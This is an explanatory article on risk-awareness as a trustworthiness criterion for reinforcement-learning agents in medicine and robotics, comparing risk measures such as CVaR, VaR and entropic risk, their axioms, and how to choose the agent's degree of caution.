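# Risk-awareness as a criterion of trustworthiness for learning agents in medicine and robotics

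## What it means for a learning agent to be aware of risk

A decision-making program is risk-aware if it can represent the bad outcomes its actions may cause, weigh them by likelihood and severity, and change its actions accordingly. Risk-awareness matters most for programs that dose drugs or steer robots, because they can perform well on average and still occasionally do someone serious harm. Most of the technical work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns to make a series of decisions from the results of earlier ones.

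In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation the agent faces, such as a patient's blood pressure and recent doses, or a robot's position and speed. The action is what the agent does next. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer uses to score how good that step was. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes, and learning means adjusting that rule. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so higher is worse, which makes costs more natural for discussing harm.

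The standard aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]. Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose treatment A causes every patient 2 units of harm, while treatment B causes 100 units each to 2 patients in 100 and none to the rest. Both average 2 units per patient, so they are equal under the standard aim. They differ in the average harm to the worst-off 5% of patients. Under A, this is still 2 units. Under B, the worst-off five in every 100 are the two with severe reactions and three unharmed patients, so they average 200/5 = 40 units.

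A designer who thinks 100 units understates how bad a severe reaction is could raise the penalty to 1,000. B then averages 20, and an ordinary agent picks A. This works when someone can set a penalty for every harm in advance, and a good deal of practical engineering relies on it. But the penalty now has to reflect both how bad the reaction is for the patient who has it and how much it matters that the harm falls on a few people. There is also often no single event to penalize. A patient may be harmed by a dozen doses, each slightly too high, with the harm showing only in the total.

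The field has neglected this problem partly because of the domains it has studied most. Luo points out in a doctoral thesis on learning under uncertainty and risk that these domains are usually deterministic or contain little randomness, while many real applications are highly random. When an action nearly always has the same result, its average and worst outcomes are close.

### A working definition

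Researchers have no agreed definition of risk. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that researchers usually define risk for the problem at hand, whether as randomness in the environment, a set of error states, or a cost with a limit on it. The definition of risk-awareness given above (represent, weigh, act) is broader than any of these, and an agent can lack any one of its three parts.

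An agent that stores only the average harm of each treatment has no separate record of severe outcomes. It stores 2 for both A and B, although B's average includes severe reactions, and no later calculation can recover them from that number.

A warehouse robot might have a long list of what can go wrong without weighing the items by likelihood or severity. If the list treats contact with a box and contact with a person as equals and gives no odds for either, the robot can either avoid everything on it and hardly move, or ignore the whole list. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues formally define a "domain risk" as a set of results where, for each result, the same action in the same state could have turned out better. The severe reaction under treatment B qualifies, and so would a minute's delay in the pharmacy. Treatment A carries no domain risk because its 2 units of harm are certain. The definition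 is useful for identifying where chance can cause harm, but like the robot's list, it leaves out likelihood and severity, which have to come from elsewhere.

The last part of risk-awareness is acting on the risk. If a dosing program calculates the figure of 40 for treatment B and displays it on a screen, but the policy that orders the drug still goes by the average, the program only has a risk monitor. It becomes risk-aware when the figure can lead it to choose a different drug, start with a smaller dose, order a blood test first, or call a physician.

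### Neighbouring terms

*Risk-averse* describes a preference for less variable or less extreme outcomes, even when the average outcome is somewhat worse. A risk-aware agent may have this preference to any degree, including none. Suppose treatment A now has a loss of 3 units instead of 2, and an agent scores each treatment by a weighted combination of its overall average loss and the average loss in its worst 5% of cases. If the worst 5% get no weight, the agent chooses B, whose average loss is 2. If they get more than 1/38 of the weight, about 2.6%, it chooses A. An agent that gives them no weight makes the same choice as one that never represented the reactions, but only the first would choose differently if the weight were raised. A single decision is therefore little evidence of awareness, and whether any amount of outside testing can prove it is a further question. An agent can also be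 cautious without being aware of risk. A rule that halves every dose is cautious in a sense, but it may be the most dangerous rule available for a patient with a severe infection.

*Safe* describes how a system behaves, regardless of how it works internally. The US National Science Foundation used the word this way when it announced 10.9 million dollars for safe AI, referring to clear safety constraints that are tested rigorously enough to ensure that unsafe behaviour does not arise in use. A slow robot arm behind a locked fence may meet that standard without representing any possible outcomes. A risk-aware agent can still be unsafe if its estimates are wrong or all its options are bad.

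An agent is *robust* if its performance holds up when conditions differ from those in training, for instance when a sensor drifts or a new hospital treats older patients. A policy of always giving treatment B could be perfectly robust and still produce the same two severe reactions per hundred patients everywhere. An agent is *uncertainty-aware* if it tracks how uncertain its predictions are, whether or not errors in them could cause harm. A delivery robot's prediction of which of two empty corridors is quicker may be very uncertain, even though choosing the slower one would harm no one.

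### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data does not remove it. If a hospital has given treatment B to a hundred thousand patients and nothing in their records predicts who will react, the next patient still has a 2 in 100 chance of reacting. Similarly, a robot whose wheels slip at random on a wet floor can learn from long experience how often they slip, but it still cannot predict the next slip.

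Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Suppose treatment B is new and the agent learns from a trial of 50 patients. The chance that none of them has a severe reaction is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and if that happens, an agent that takes the data at face value will prefer B to A by a wide margin. For a robot, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use the example of a hole in the ground. In a world without chance, the hole is dangerous only to an agent that has not yet learned where it is. They call this an exploration risk, a result that is both undesirable and insufficiently explored, and note that it is the only type of risk that enough knowledge can eliminate.

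The boundary between chance and missing knowledge depends on what the agent observes. If a genetic test turned out to predict the reaction to B, testing the patient could resolve uncertainty that had looked like pure chance.

An agent can respond to chance only by choosing among gambles. When the problem is its own ignorance, it can also gather information or leave the decision to someone who knows more, but that requires some estimate of how much it does not know. Rare harms make that estimate hard to get for the same reason they make the trial of 50 misleading. According to the abstract of *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, an NSF grant to Carnegie Mellon University, existing techniques often assume data that resemble the situation of use and contain enough risk events, and these assumptions frequently fail in real settings.

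### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it merits people's trust, whether or not they trust it. Lyu, Yang and colleagues treat trust as a subjective perception in which perceived risk plays an essential part in *TDM*, a paper on making automated decisions interpretable. People may misjudge a system, refusing a sound one because it is unfamiliar or relying on a poor one because it has not failed yet. In *Towards Trustworthy Decision-Making in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Lyu (2022) warns of "blind trust" in a system that performs well but remains prone to errors, and asks for AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust".

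Trust scores can also fail to reflect whether an agent deserves trust. *TDM* includes a trust score based on how often the agent succeeds at each subtask, and Lyu and colleagues argue that a reliable success rate amounts to minimising perceived risk. That is reasonable when all failures are about equally severe. But if every patient who suffers no harm counts as a success, treatment B scores 98% and treatment A scores zero. A success rate measures how often failures happen, not how severe they are, so for a system with rare, severe failures it can rise without any improvement in the worst cases.

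### Where risk-awareness became a criterion

The abstract of NSF award IIS-1910794 lists two "critical factors" for establishing the trustworthiness of autonomous systems, explainability and risk-awareness, and names control, robotics, e-commerce and medical treatment as applications. The award funded *TIDES* (2019), a project by Levent Yilmaz and Bo Liu, computer scientists at Auburn University, that ran from October 2019 to September 2022. The abstract does not define risk-awareness, but it lists three products. Two concern explanation: a framework that plans in human-readable symbols and a method for learning policies as logical rules. The third is an improved approach to risk-sensitive policy search, which adjusts a policy directly with risk as part of the aim. The approach was meant to be easy to use, without "the burden of tuning multi-timescale stepsizes". Several earlier methods update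 the policy alongside running estimates of the average and the variance. Some of these must change much faster than others, so the user has to find workable speeds by hand.

*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) presents a method for finding a policy that performs well on average and varies little. The method minimises E[C] + λ·Var(C), where C is the cost of a single step, E[C] is its mean, Var(C) is its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and λ sets how much the variance counts. The mean depends on the policy, so the penalty on each step changes whenever the policy does, but standard algorithms assume that step costs are fixed. The method therefore works in rounds. Each round measures the current policy's average step cost, y, then holds y fixed and replaces each step's cost c with c + λ(c − y)², which adds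 a penalty for differing from y. With y fixed, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to improve the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that no round makes the objective worse, provided that each round solves its problem exactly.

They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with random noise on every action, against TD3, a leading algorithm that optimizes only the average return. On a score of average return minus variance, the risk-averse version beat TD3 in six of the eight tasks. The loss in average return differed greatly between tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, the variance fell by 71% and the average return by only 3%, while for a running robot the variance fell by 98% and the average return by 44%. The score is somewhat suspect because in five of the six winning tasks its percentage gain almost exactly matches the fall in variance, which suggests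 that variance dominates it in those tasks. (The exception is a swimming robot, whose score rose by only 4% while its variance fell by 53%.) But the risk-averse version also won six of the eight tasks on the ratio of average return to standard deviation, a fairer measure, so the result does not depend on the choice of score.

The result is limited evidence of risk-awareness, because variance counts unusually good outcomes the same way as unusually bad ones. Low variance shows that the robot is consistent, but not whether it ever falls badly. The method also controls the variance of the reward at each step as a proxy for the variance of the total reward, which can be up to 1/(1 − γ)² times as large, or 10,000 times at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

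An agent that has to learn from long unbroken runs is likely to pass through dangerous states during training. A second paper, *TOPS*, addresses this with an algorithm that learns from single transitions, each made up of one state, one action and the state that follows. *TOPS* claims a proof that the algorithm reaches the best policy overall, about as fast as methods that ignore risk. The proof assumes that after k rounds, the average return is within c/√k of what the risk-averse optimum achieves, for some constant c. *STOPS* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports a sign error in a previously published proof and uses this assumption to get round the broken step. The rate comes from results on risk-neutral methods in similar settings. The assumption may well hold, but it means the argument assumes convergence in the average return in order to prove convergence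 in the risk-adjusted score.

The tests in *TOPS* also use simulated robots. The award lists medical treatment among its applications, but neither paper includes it in its evaluation. Most of the other work that NSF lists under the award concerns simulation and how to learn about one policy from data produced by another.

### Beside explainability and robustness

Lists of what makes a system trustworthy don't always include risk-awareness. Liu (2021) presented this research in a talk, in nearly the wording of the award, but named explainability and safety as the two critical factors. *TDM* lists fairness, robustness and explainability. The abstract of another NSF award, on trustworthy reinforcement learning, lists privacy, robustness and fairness. By contrast, the case for NSF's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making*, a grant to the University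 of Miami that began in July 2026, is based entirely on rare catastrophic events that an average conceals. That grant mentions clinical support and autonomous technologies. Counting lists can't settle whether risk-awareness should be a separate criterion. The better argument for making it one is that a system can meet the other criteria without being aware of risk.

Suppose a policy gives patients the treatment with the lowest average harm, or the cheaper one if two are equal. The policy is easy to understand, and if B is cheaper, every patient gets B. The explanation would help an alert reviewer spot the fault, but it doesn't correct it, and its clarity may reassure a less alert reviewer. *TDM* acknowledges that interpretability can induce unwarranted trust in unreliable agents.

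A risk-aware agent still needs to be explainable. A neural network might predict the full range of harms for each patient and choose with suitable caution, while no clinician could tell whether its 2% estimate for severe reactions reflected physiology or a quirk in how one hospital recorded them. The agent also needs to be robust. If a laboratory changes its blood test and every reading shifts by a tenth, an agent that is not robust to the change will still weigh bad outcomes carefully, but its predictions of those outcomes will be wrong.

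## Choosing a measure of risk

To weigh bad outcomes, an agent has to compare whole distributions of cost. Most methods do this with a risk measure, a rule that reduces each distribution to a single number. If Z is the uncertain total cost of a course of action, ρ(Z) is its risk, and the agent picks the action with the lowest risk. The choice of measure can change which action that is. Treatment A, which causes every patient 2 units of harm, has a risk of 2 under all the common measures. Treatment B, which harms 2 patients in 100 by 100 units each, can have a risk anywhere from 0 to 198, depending on the measure.

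### The common measures

The expected cost, E[Z], weights each outcome by its probability and gives B a risk of 2. The worst case, max Z, ignores probability and gives 100. Most drugs and journeys can cause harm in the worst case, so an agent that minimises the worst-case cost may do nothing. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous car that would stay in the garage because its goal is never to crash.

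Mean plus variance, E[Z] + β·Var(Z), penalises spread, with β setting the size of the penalty. At β = 1, B scores 2 + 196 = 198, which is more than the worst harm it can do, because variance is in squared units. Variance also penalises unusually low costs. One way to avoid this is to count only deviations above the mean, as in the mean plus upper semideviation, E[Z] + λ·√E[max(Z − E[Z], 0)²], which gives B about 15.9 at λ = 1.

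Value at Risk, VaR_α(Z), is the smallest number z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α. At α = 0.05, B has a VaR of 0, because only 2% of patients suffer any harm. An agent that minimises VaR at this level therefore picks B over A. Many engineers use VaR in the form of a chance constraint, a rule such as "the probability of a cost above d must be at most α", which is equivalent to VaR_α(Z) ≤ d. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size, because a cost just above d counts the same as one far above it.

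Conditional Value at Risk is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. A formula that also works when the cut-off falls in the middle of a lump of equal outcomes is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α }.

Here s is a trial cut-off, and the second term is the average excess over s, divided by α. The VaR is always an optimal choice of s. For B at α = 0.05, the VaR is 0 and the average excess over 0 is 2, so the formula gives 2/0.05 = 40, which is the figure for the worst-off five patients in every hundred.

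Entropic risk is (1/θ)·ln E[exp(θZ)], where θ > 0 sets the degree of aversion. The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight. For small θ, entropic risk is close to E[Z] + (θ/2)·Var(Z), and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. B's entropic risk is 3.4 at θ = 0.01, 27 at θ = 0.05 and 61 at θ = 0.1. In their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), Wang and Chapman note that α can be interpreted directly as a share of outcomes, whereas θ can be interpreted only loosely, as a weight on the variance.

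Entropic Value at Risk (EVaR) uses the same exponential but takes a level α instead of θ. It is the lowest value of (1/θ)·ln(E[exp(θZ)]/α) over all θ > 0, which for B at α = 0.05 is about 87. If large costs are common enough, the average of exp(θZ) is infinite for every θ > 0, so both entropic measures are infinite.

At any given level, VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR, so a robot that keeps its CVaR or EVaR below a limit also satisfies the corresponding chance constraint, as Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk-Aware Robotics*. The three measures differ most when costs are lopsided. The formulas in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) show that, for normally distributed costs, the choice of measure only changes how many standard deviations are added to the mean. At α = 0.05, that number is 1.64 for VaR, 2.06 for CVaR and 2.45 for EVaR.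 For B, whose harm is rare and large, VaR is 0, CVaR is 40 and EVaR is 87.

### Six axioms for robots

One way to choose among so many candidates is to ask what properties any sensible measure should have. For finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties and called measures that have all of them coherent. The idea spread well beyond academia. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR in its guidelines on market risk with CVaR, which is coherent, unlike VaR.

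Majumdar and Pavone argue for six properties in robotics, the original four and two more. To explain them, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner has deposited enough money to cover the costs it may cause. The deposit is ρ(Z). A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost and a very cautious one for the worst case. The costs must be in money for this to make sense, which the authors adopt as a preliminary axiom. The six properties are:

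1. Monotonicity: if Z is no higher than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). When one car costs less than another in both sun and rain, the agency cannot ask for a larger deposit on it.
2. Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. A toll of 50 dollars on every trip adds 50 dollars to the deposit.
3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(kZ) = k·ρ(Z) for any k ≥ 0. Majumdar and Pavone justify this as a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.
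4. Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.
5. Comonotone additivity: if Z and Z′ always rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Robots that fail in the same conditions get no discount.
6. Law invariance: if Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). If sun and rain are equally likely, a cost of 1 in sun and 10 in rain is as risky as the reverse.

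Coherence consists of monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity.

| Measure | Risk of treatment B | Axioms satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | all six |
| Worst case | 100 | all six |
| Mean plus variance (β = 1) | 198 | translation invariance, law invariance |
| Mean plus upper semideviation (λ = 1) | 15.9 | all except comonotone additivity |
| VaR (α = 0.05) | 0 | all except subadditivity |
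| CVaR (α = 0.05) | 40 | all six |
| Entropic risk (θ = 0.05) | 27 | monotonicity, translation invariance, law invariance |
| EVaR (α = 0.05) | 87 | all except comonotone additivity |

Most of these entries follow Majumdar and Pavone; the exceptions are mean plus variance and EVaR. They credit mean plus variance with law invariance alone, which looks like an oversight, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so the measure is also translation invariant. They leave out EVaR, which Akella and colleagues class as coherent. EVaR lacks comonotone additivity. For example, if one harm of 100 units strikes 2% of patients and another of 100 units strikes half of those same patients, their EVaRs at α = 0.05 are 86.6 and 76.8, which add up to 163.4, but the EVaR of the two harms together is 154.9.

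A simple example shows that VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing 100 dollars of damage. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each is zero, so an agency that used VaR would ask for no deposit on either robot alone. But it would ask for 100 dollars on the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. With CVaR, the deposit would be 80 dollars on each robot alone and 103.20 dollars on the pair, which is less than the 160 dollars for the two separately.

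### How mean plus variance and VaR go wrong

Majumdar and Pavone give an example of a decision that each of these two measures can lead to. In the example for mean plus variance, a robot faces four equally likely disturbances. Controller C costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the disturbance, and controller D costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so D is never better than C and is worse in one case. C has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, which add up to 3.75. D has a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 0.6875, which add up to 3.4375. A robot that minimises mean plus variance therefore picks D, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it increases the mean. The method that Zhang and colleagues tested on simulated robots applies this kind of score at every step, so in principle it could also reject a lower cost just because it is unusual.

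CVaR is monotone, so it can never rank D ahead of C, but it doesn't always rank C ahead of D. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is 3 and 4 for both controllers, so both have a CVaR of 3.5. C ranks ahead only when α is above 0.75, because only then does CVaR include C's lowest-cost outcome. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that, for any continuous distribution of costs, reducing every cost below the VaR by a million changes neither VaR nor CVaR.

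They recommend EVaR partly because it takes the whole distribution into account. At α = 0.5, EVaR is 3.70 for C and 3.72 for D, but at α = 0.25 or below it too is the same for both. Another remedy is to keep CVaR and break ties. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proposes choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that minimise CVaR. A designer can also give the expected cost a small weight alongside CVaR, which is enough to put C ahead at every level.

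In the example for VaR, the three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. One action costs 1, 2 or 3, and another costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first action and 1.99 for the second, so an agent that minimises VaR takes a 20% chance of losing 10 billion to save 0.01. CVaR at the same level averages the worst 20% of outcomes with the next-worst 10%, which gives about 2.67 for the first action and 6.7 billion for the second.

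This mistake arises because VaR does not reflect how large costs are beyond the cut-off. It has little to do with subadditivity, the only one of the six axioms that VaR does not satisfy. The axioms still help, because every measure that satisfies all six is at least as high as the expected cost, which is 2 billion for the ruinous option.

### Caution about chance and caution about the model

Coherent measures have another interpretation, which links risk to errors in the agent's model. According to a result known as the representation theorem, every coherent measure can be written as

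ρ(Z) = max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z],

where 𝒫 is a fixed set of probability distributions. In other words, the agent starts with a set of distributions it treats as plausible, works out the average cost under each, and takes the highest. For the expected cost, the set contains only the agent's own estimate. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as the agent estimates. At α = 0.05, the most harmful distribution for treatment B makes severe reactions 20 times as common, raising their chance from 2% to 40%. The average harm over all patients is then 40 units, the same as the average over the worst 5% of patients under the agent's estimate. EVaR limits the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to ln(1/α). Under this limit,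 the chance of a severe reaction can rise to about 87%.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the result for CVaR to a series of decisions. In its model, an adversary can multiply the probability of each transition between states, as long as the product of the factors along any path is no more than a budget η. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η. With a budget of 20, the adversary can make one bad step 20 times as likely, or ten bad steps about 1.35 times as likely each.

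Entropic risk is the highest value, over all distributions, of the average cost minus a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the agent's estimate. Because it is not coherent, it cannot be written as the worst average cost over a fixed set of distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers in more detail the links between risk-averse planning and planning with an uncertain model.

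The theorem gives a good reason to use a coherent measure, but the measure may not protect against outcomes the agent has never seen. An outcome with an estimated probability of zero still has a probability of zero after multiplication. If an agent has seen 50 patients take B without a severe reaction and uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, B's CVaR is 0 at every level. The set of plausible distributions also doesn't reflect how much data the agent has. B's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 40 whether the estimate of 2% comes from 50 patients or from a hundred thousand, so α alone can't separate caution about chance from caution about ignorance.

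CVaR is also sensitive to errors in the model. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) proves that CVaR and related measures are not robust to contamination of the distribution, which means mixing in a small share of another distribution. For example, if the true chance of a severe reaction to B is 3% and not 2%, the expected harm rises by 1 unit and the CVaR by 20. Even a small share of outcomes can raise CVaR by any amount if their harm is large enough. An agent that minimises CVaR guards against a limited set of errors, but someone who reads its CVaR should not trust the figure more than the estimates behind it.

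Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that the measures satisfying all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. They call these distortion risk metrics, and other researchers call them spectral risk measures. The expected cost is CVaR at α = 1, so a weighted average of the expected cost and the average cost in the worst 5% of cases belongs to the class. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) plans with spectral measures and cites earlier arguments for using them in robotics. Someone who accepts the axioms still has to choose the weights, and that choice depends on how cautious the agent should be.

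### Money, scale and diversification

The first difficulty with the axioms is that a deposit can cover repairs, fuel and delays but cannot make good a patient's death. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) checks the axioms for AI agents in finance and finds that monotonicity holds but translation invariance does not. There, the counterpart of the deposit is containment, which means measures that limit the harm an agent can do. Containment works only some of the time and reduces harm by a proportion, so no fixed amount of it cancels a fixed amount of harm. Each additional unit also reduces harm by less, and the first unit reduces it by nearly ten times as much as the last.

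The formulas require less than the story of the deposit does, but they still need a scale on which adding and averaging make sense. Oncologists grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and averaging those grades treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. VaR needs only the order of the grades, while CVaR needs the distances between them to be right. A designer who wants to use CVaR for a dosing agent therefore has to decide how many mild reactions are as bad as a severe one, and none of the six axioms helps with that.

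Positive homogeneity is also open to dispute. *Deep Hedging* (2022), on trading strategies that limit financial risk, calls the property "somewhat unnatural" because risk should grow faster than the size of a position. A company that can pay for one crash might go bankrupt if the same crash cost twice as much. Entropic risk does grow faster. In an example from Wang and Chapman, doubling an uncertain cost in every outcome raises its entropic risk from about 1.86 to 3.81, slightly more than double.

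Majumdar and Pavone's argument from units doesn't settle whether a risk measure should be positively homogeneous. The parameter θ in entropic risk also has units, such as 1/dollars, and if a designer converts it along with the costs, entropic risk changes by the same conversion factor as the costs. The choice turns instead on how measured risk should change when the stakes themselves double, which probably depends on who bears the loss. The 2026 paper on AI agents also drops positive homogeneity, on the grounds that risk grows faster than the scale of deployment once the people overseeing the agents have no capacity left.

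Majumdar and Pavone themselves raise doubts about diversification. They consider a humanoid robot whose cost adds a penalty for leaning away from the vertical to a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. They suggest that subadditivity and comonotone additivity matter mainly for high-level decisions, but leave open whether to drop or replace them for low-level control. Wang and Chapman read subadditivity more broadly, as a property of systems whose components interact without working against each other, and see applications in robotics and healthcare.

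That broader reading needs some care because two drugs may react with each other, and two robots in the same aisle may collide. The cost of using both is then more than Z + Z′, where Z and Z′ are the costs of using each alone. The measure is still subadditive, but subadditivity does not show whether the combination is safe.

Even when costs add up, the discount for combining them can be too large. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues show that subadditive capital requirements for insurers can increase the risk of a shortfall after a merger. The same can happen with robots. Suppose two robots each have an independent 5% chance of causing 100 dollars of damage. At α = 0.05 the CVaR of each is 100 dollars, and separate deposits of that size cover every possible loss. The CVaR of the pair is 105 dollars, so a joint deposit of that size leaves 95 dollars of damage uncovered if both robots fail, which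 has a 1 in 400 chance of happening. Subadditivity doesn't require a discount this large, since the worst-case measure is also subadditive and gives the full 200 dollars.

A designer can keep only the axioms they find convincing. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) studies agents that act together with limited information, and argues that risk-aware behaviour requires only a few basic properties, not coherence. Monotonicity is the hardest to give up, because without it an agent may choose an action that is worse in some outcomes and better in none.

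### The expected-utility objection

Expected-utility theorists hold that a separate measure of risk is unnecessary. Their argument rests on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) takes as a starting point. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions of rationality, some function u exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average of u. In terms of costs, the designer chooses a function φ(z) that measures how bad a cost of z is, and the agent minimises E[φ(Z)]. If φ curves upwards, so that each extra unit of harm counts for more than the last, the agent is risk-averse. A simple example is raising the penalty for a severe reaction to 1,000 units so that the agent picks treatment A.

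CVaR can violate independence, one of the four conditions, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third possibility. Suppose 10% of patients will die of an unrelated cause whichever treatment they receive, and each death counts as 200 units of harm. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes are then all unrelated deaths. CVaR and EVaR are both 200 for either treatment, so an agent that minimises either measure no longer has a reason to avoid B. An expected-utility agent would still choose A, because the unrelated deaths add the same amount to both treatments' scores. A designer can avoid this problem by counting only the harm that the treatment causes, but that requires knowing which harms those are.

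Majumdar and Pavone object to expected utility on two grounds. The first is that adjusting the costs until the agent behaves cautiously can become what they call "cost function hacking", and careless adjustments can lead to irrational behaviour. This is a fair warning, though a designer can also keep adjusting α until the results look right. The second is that expected utility does not describe how people choose. In experiments, people avoid gambles whose odds they don't know, even when an expected-utility calculation gives no reason to. Coherent measures fit this behaviour better, since each one takes the worst average over a set of possible odds. But an expected-utility theorist can answer that people are making a mistake that a robot need not copy. The experiments matter more if the robot is meant to act as the people it serves would want.

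Later work tends to treat the two approaches as compatible. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) argues that a utility ranks prospects by preference, while a coherent measure assesses exposure to loss. A designer can combine them, for example by maximising utility subject to a limit on CVaR. This seems sensible when a regulator sets the limit and the user has preferences within it. The objection from independence remains, however, because it also applies to the limit.

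*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) connects the two more closely through a measure called utility-based shortfall. For the certification agency, this is the smallest deposit m for which E[ℓ(Z − m)] is at most a chosen threshold, where ℓ is an increasing function that scores the loss remaining after the deposit. If ℓ(x) = exp(θx) and the threshold is 1, the condition becomes E[exp(θZ)] ≤ exp(θm), and the smallest such m is (1/θ)·ln E[exp(θZ)], which is the entropic risk. Entropic risk is therefore a deposit that satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, and it also ranks gambles by expected utility.

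Exponential utility also has practical advantages for decisions over many steps. According to *Deep Hedging*, it is the only utility other than the plain average that is time-consistent, meaning the agent's assessments at successive steps agree with each other. An agent that minimises entropic risk needs to know only its current state, while one that minimises the CVaR of the total cost generally has to keep track of what has already happened. Wang and Chapman report that in their earlier simulations, finding a policy for a thermostat took 2 minutes with exponential utility and 25 minutes with CVaR. For a stormwater system with two state variables, it took 10 minutes with exponential utility and 136 hours with CVaR, although they had not designed their code for speed.

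Wang and Chapman think the right measure depends on the application, and they do not conclude that exponential utility is always the better choice. Variance may be adequate for measuring how far a car strays from its planned path on an ordinary drive, because deviation to either side is unwelcome. In a flood, only high water does harm, so they suggest the CVaR of the maximum water level, which a city can interpret directly as the average peak level in a given worst fraction of cases.

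## Deciding how cautious the agent should be

CVaR does not specify the level α, and the choice of α can determine which treatment a patient gets. Suppose 1.8% of patients have severe reactions to treatment B, instead of the 2% in the earlier examples. Each reaction still causes 100 units of harm, so B now averages 1.8 units per patient, while treatment A still causes everyone 2 units. For any α of at least 1.8%, B's CVaR is 1.8/α.

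| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Agent's choice | Reaction rate below which the agent picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | B | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | either | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.6 | A | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 36 | A | 0.1% |

The last column indicates how much average harm caution can add. At α = 0.05, the agent refuses B unless fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 has a severe reaction. If 2 in 1,000 did, the agent would still choose A, even though 10,000 patients would suffer about 2,000 units of harm under B and 20,000 under A. Two doctors could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the agent should choose A. A larger trial would improve the estimate of the reaction rate, but choosing α would still require a value judgement about how much extra average harm to accept to avoid the worst outcomes.

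A designer who never thinks about α still makes a judgement about how cautious the agent should be. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) points out that designers usually specify the agent's goals and have it maximise their expected value. In CVaR terms this means α = 1, and Thoma argues that designers have adopted this approach largely without question.

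### One patient or ten thousand

Thoma connects the right degree of caution to what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent makes decisions on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. It could represent the individual user, who faces one gamble, or the designer or regulator, whose choice applies to thousands of gambles at once.

For one patient, B means accepting a 1.8% chance of 100 units of harm to avoid a certain 2 units. Thoma argues that turning down this kind of gamble is neither irrational nor immoral, even for someone who counts every unit of harm equally. If so, an agent acting for the patient should be able to turn it down too.

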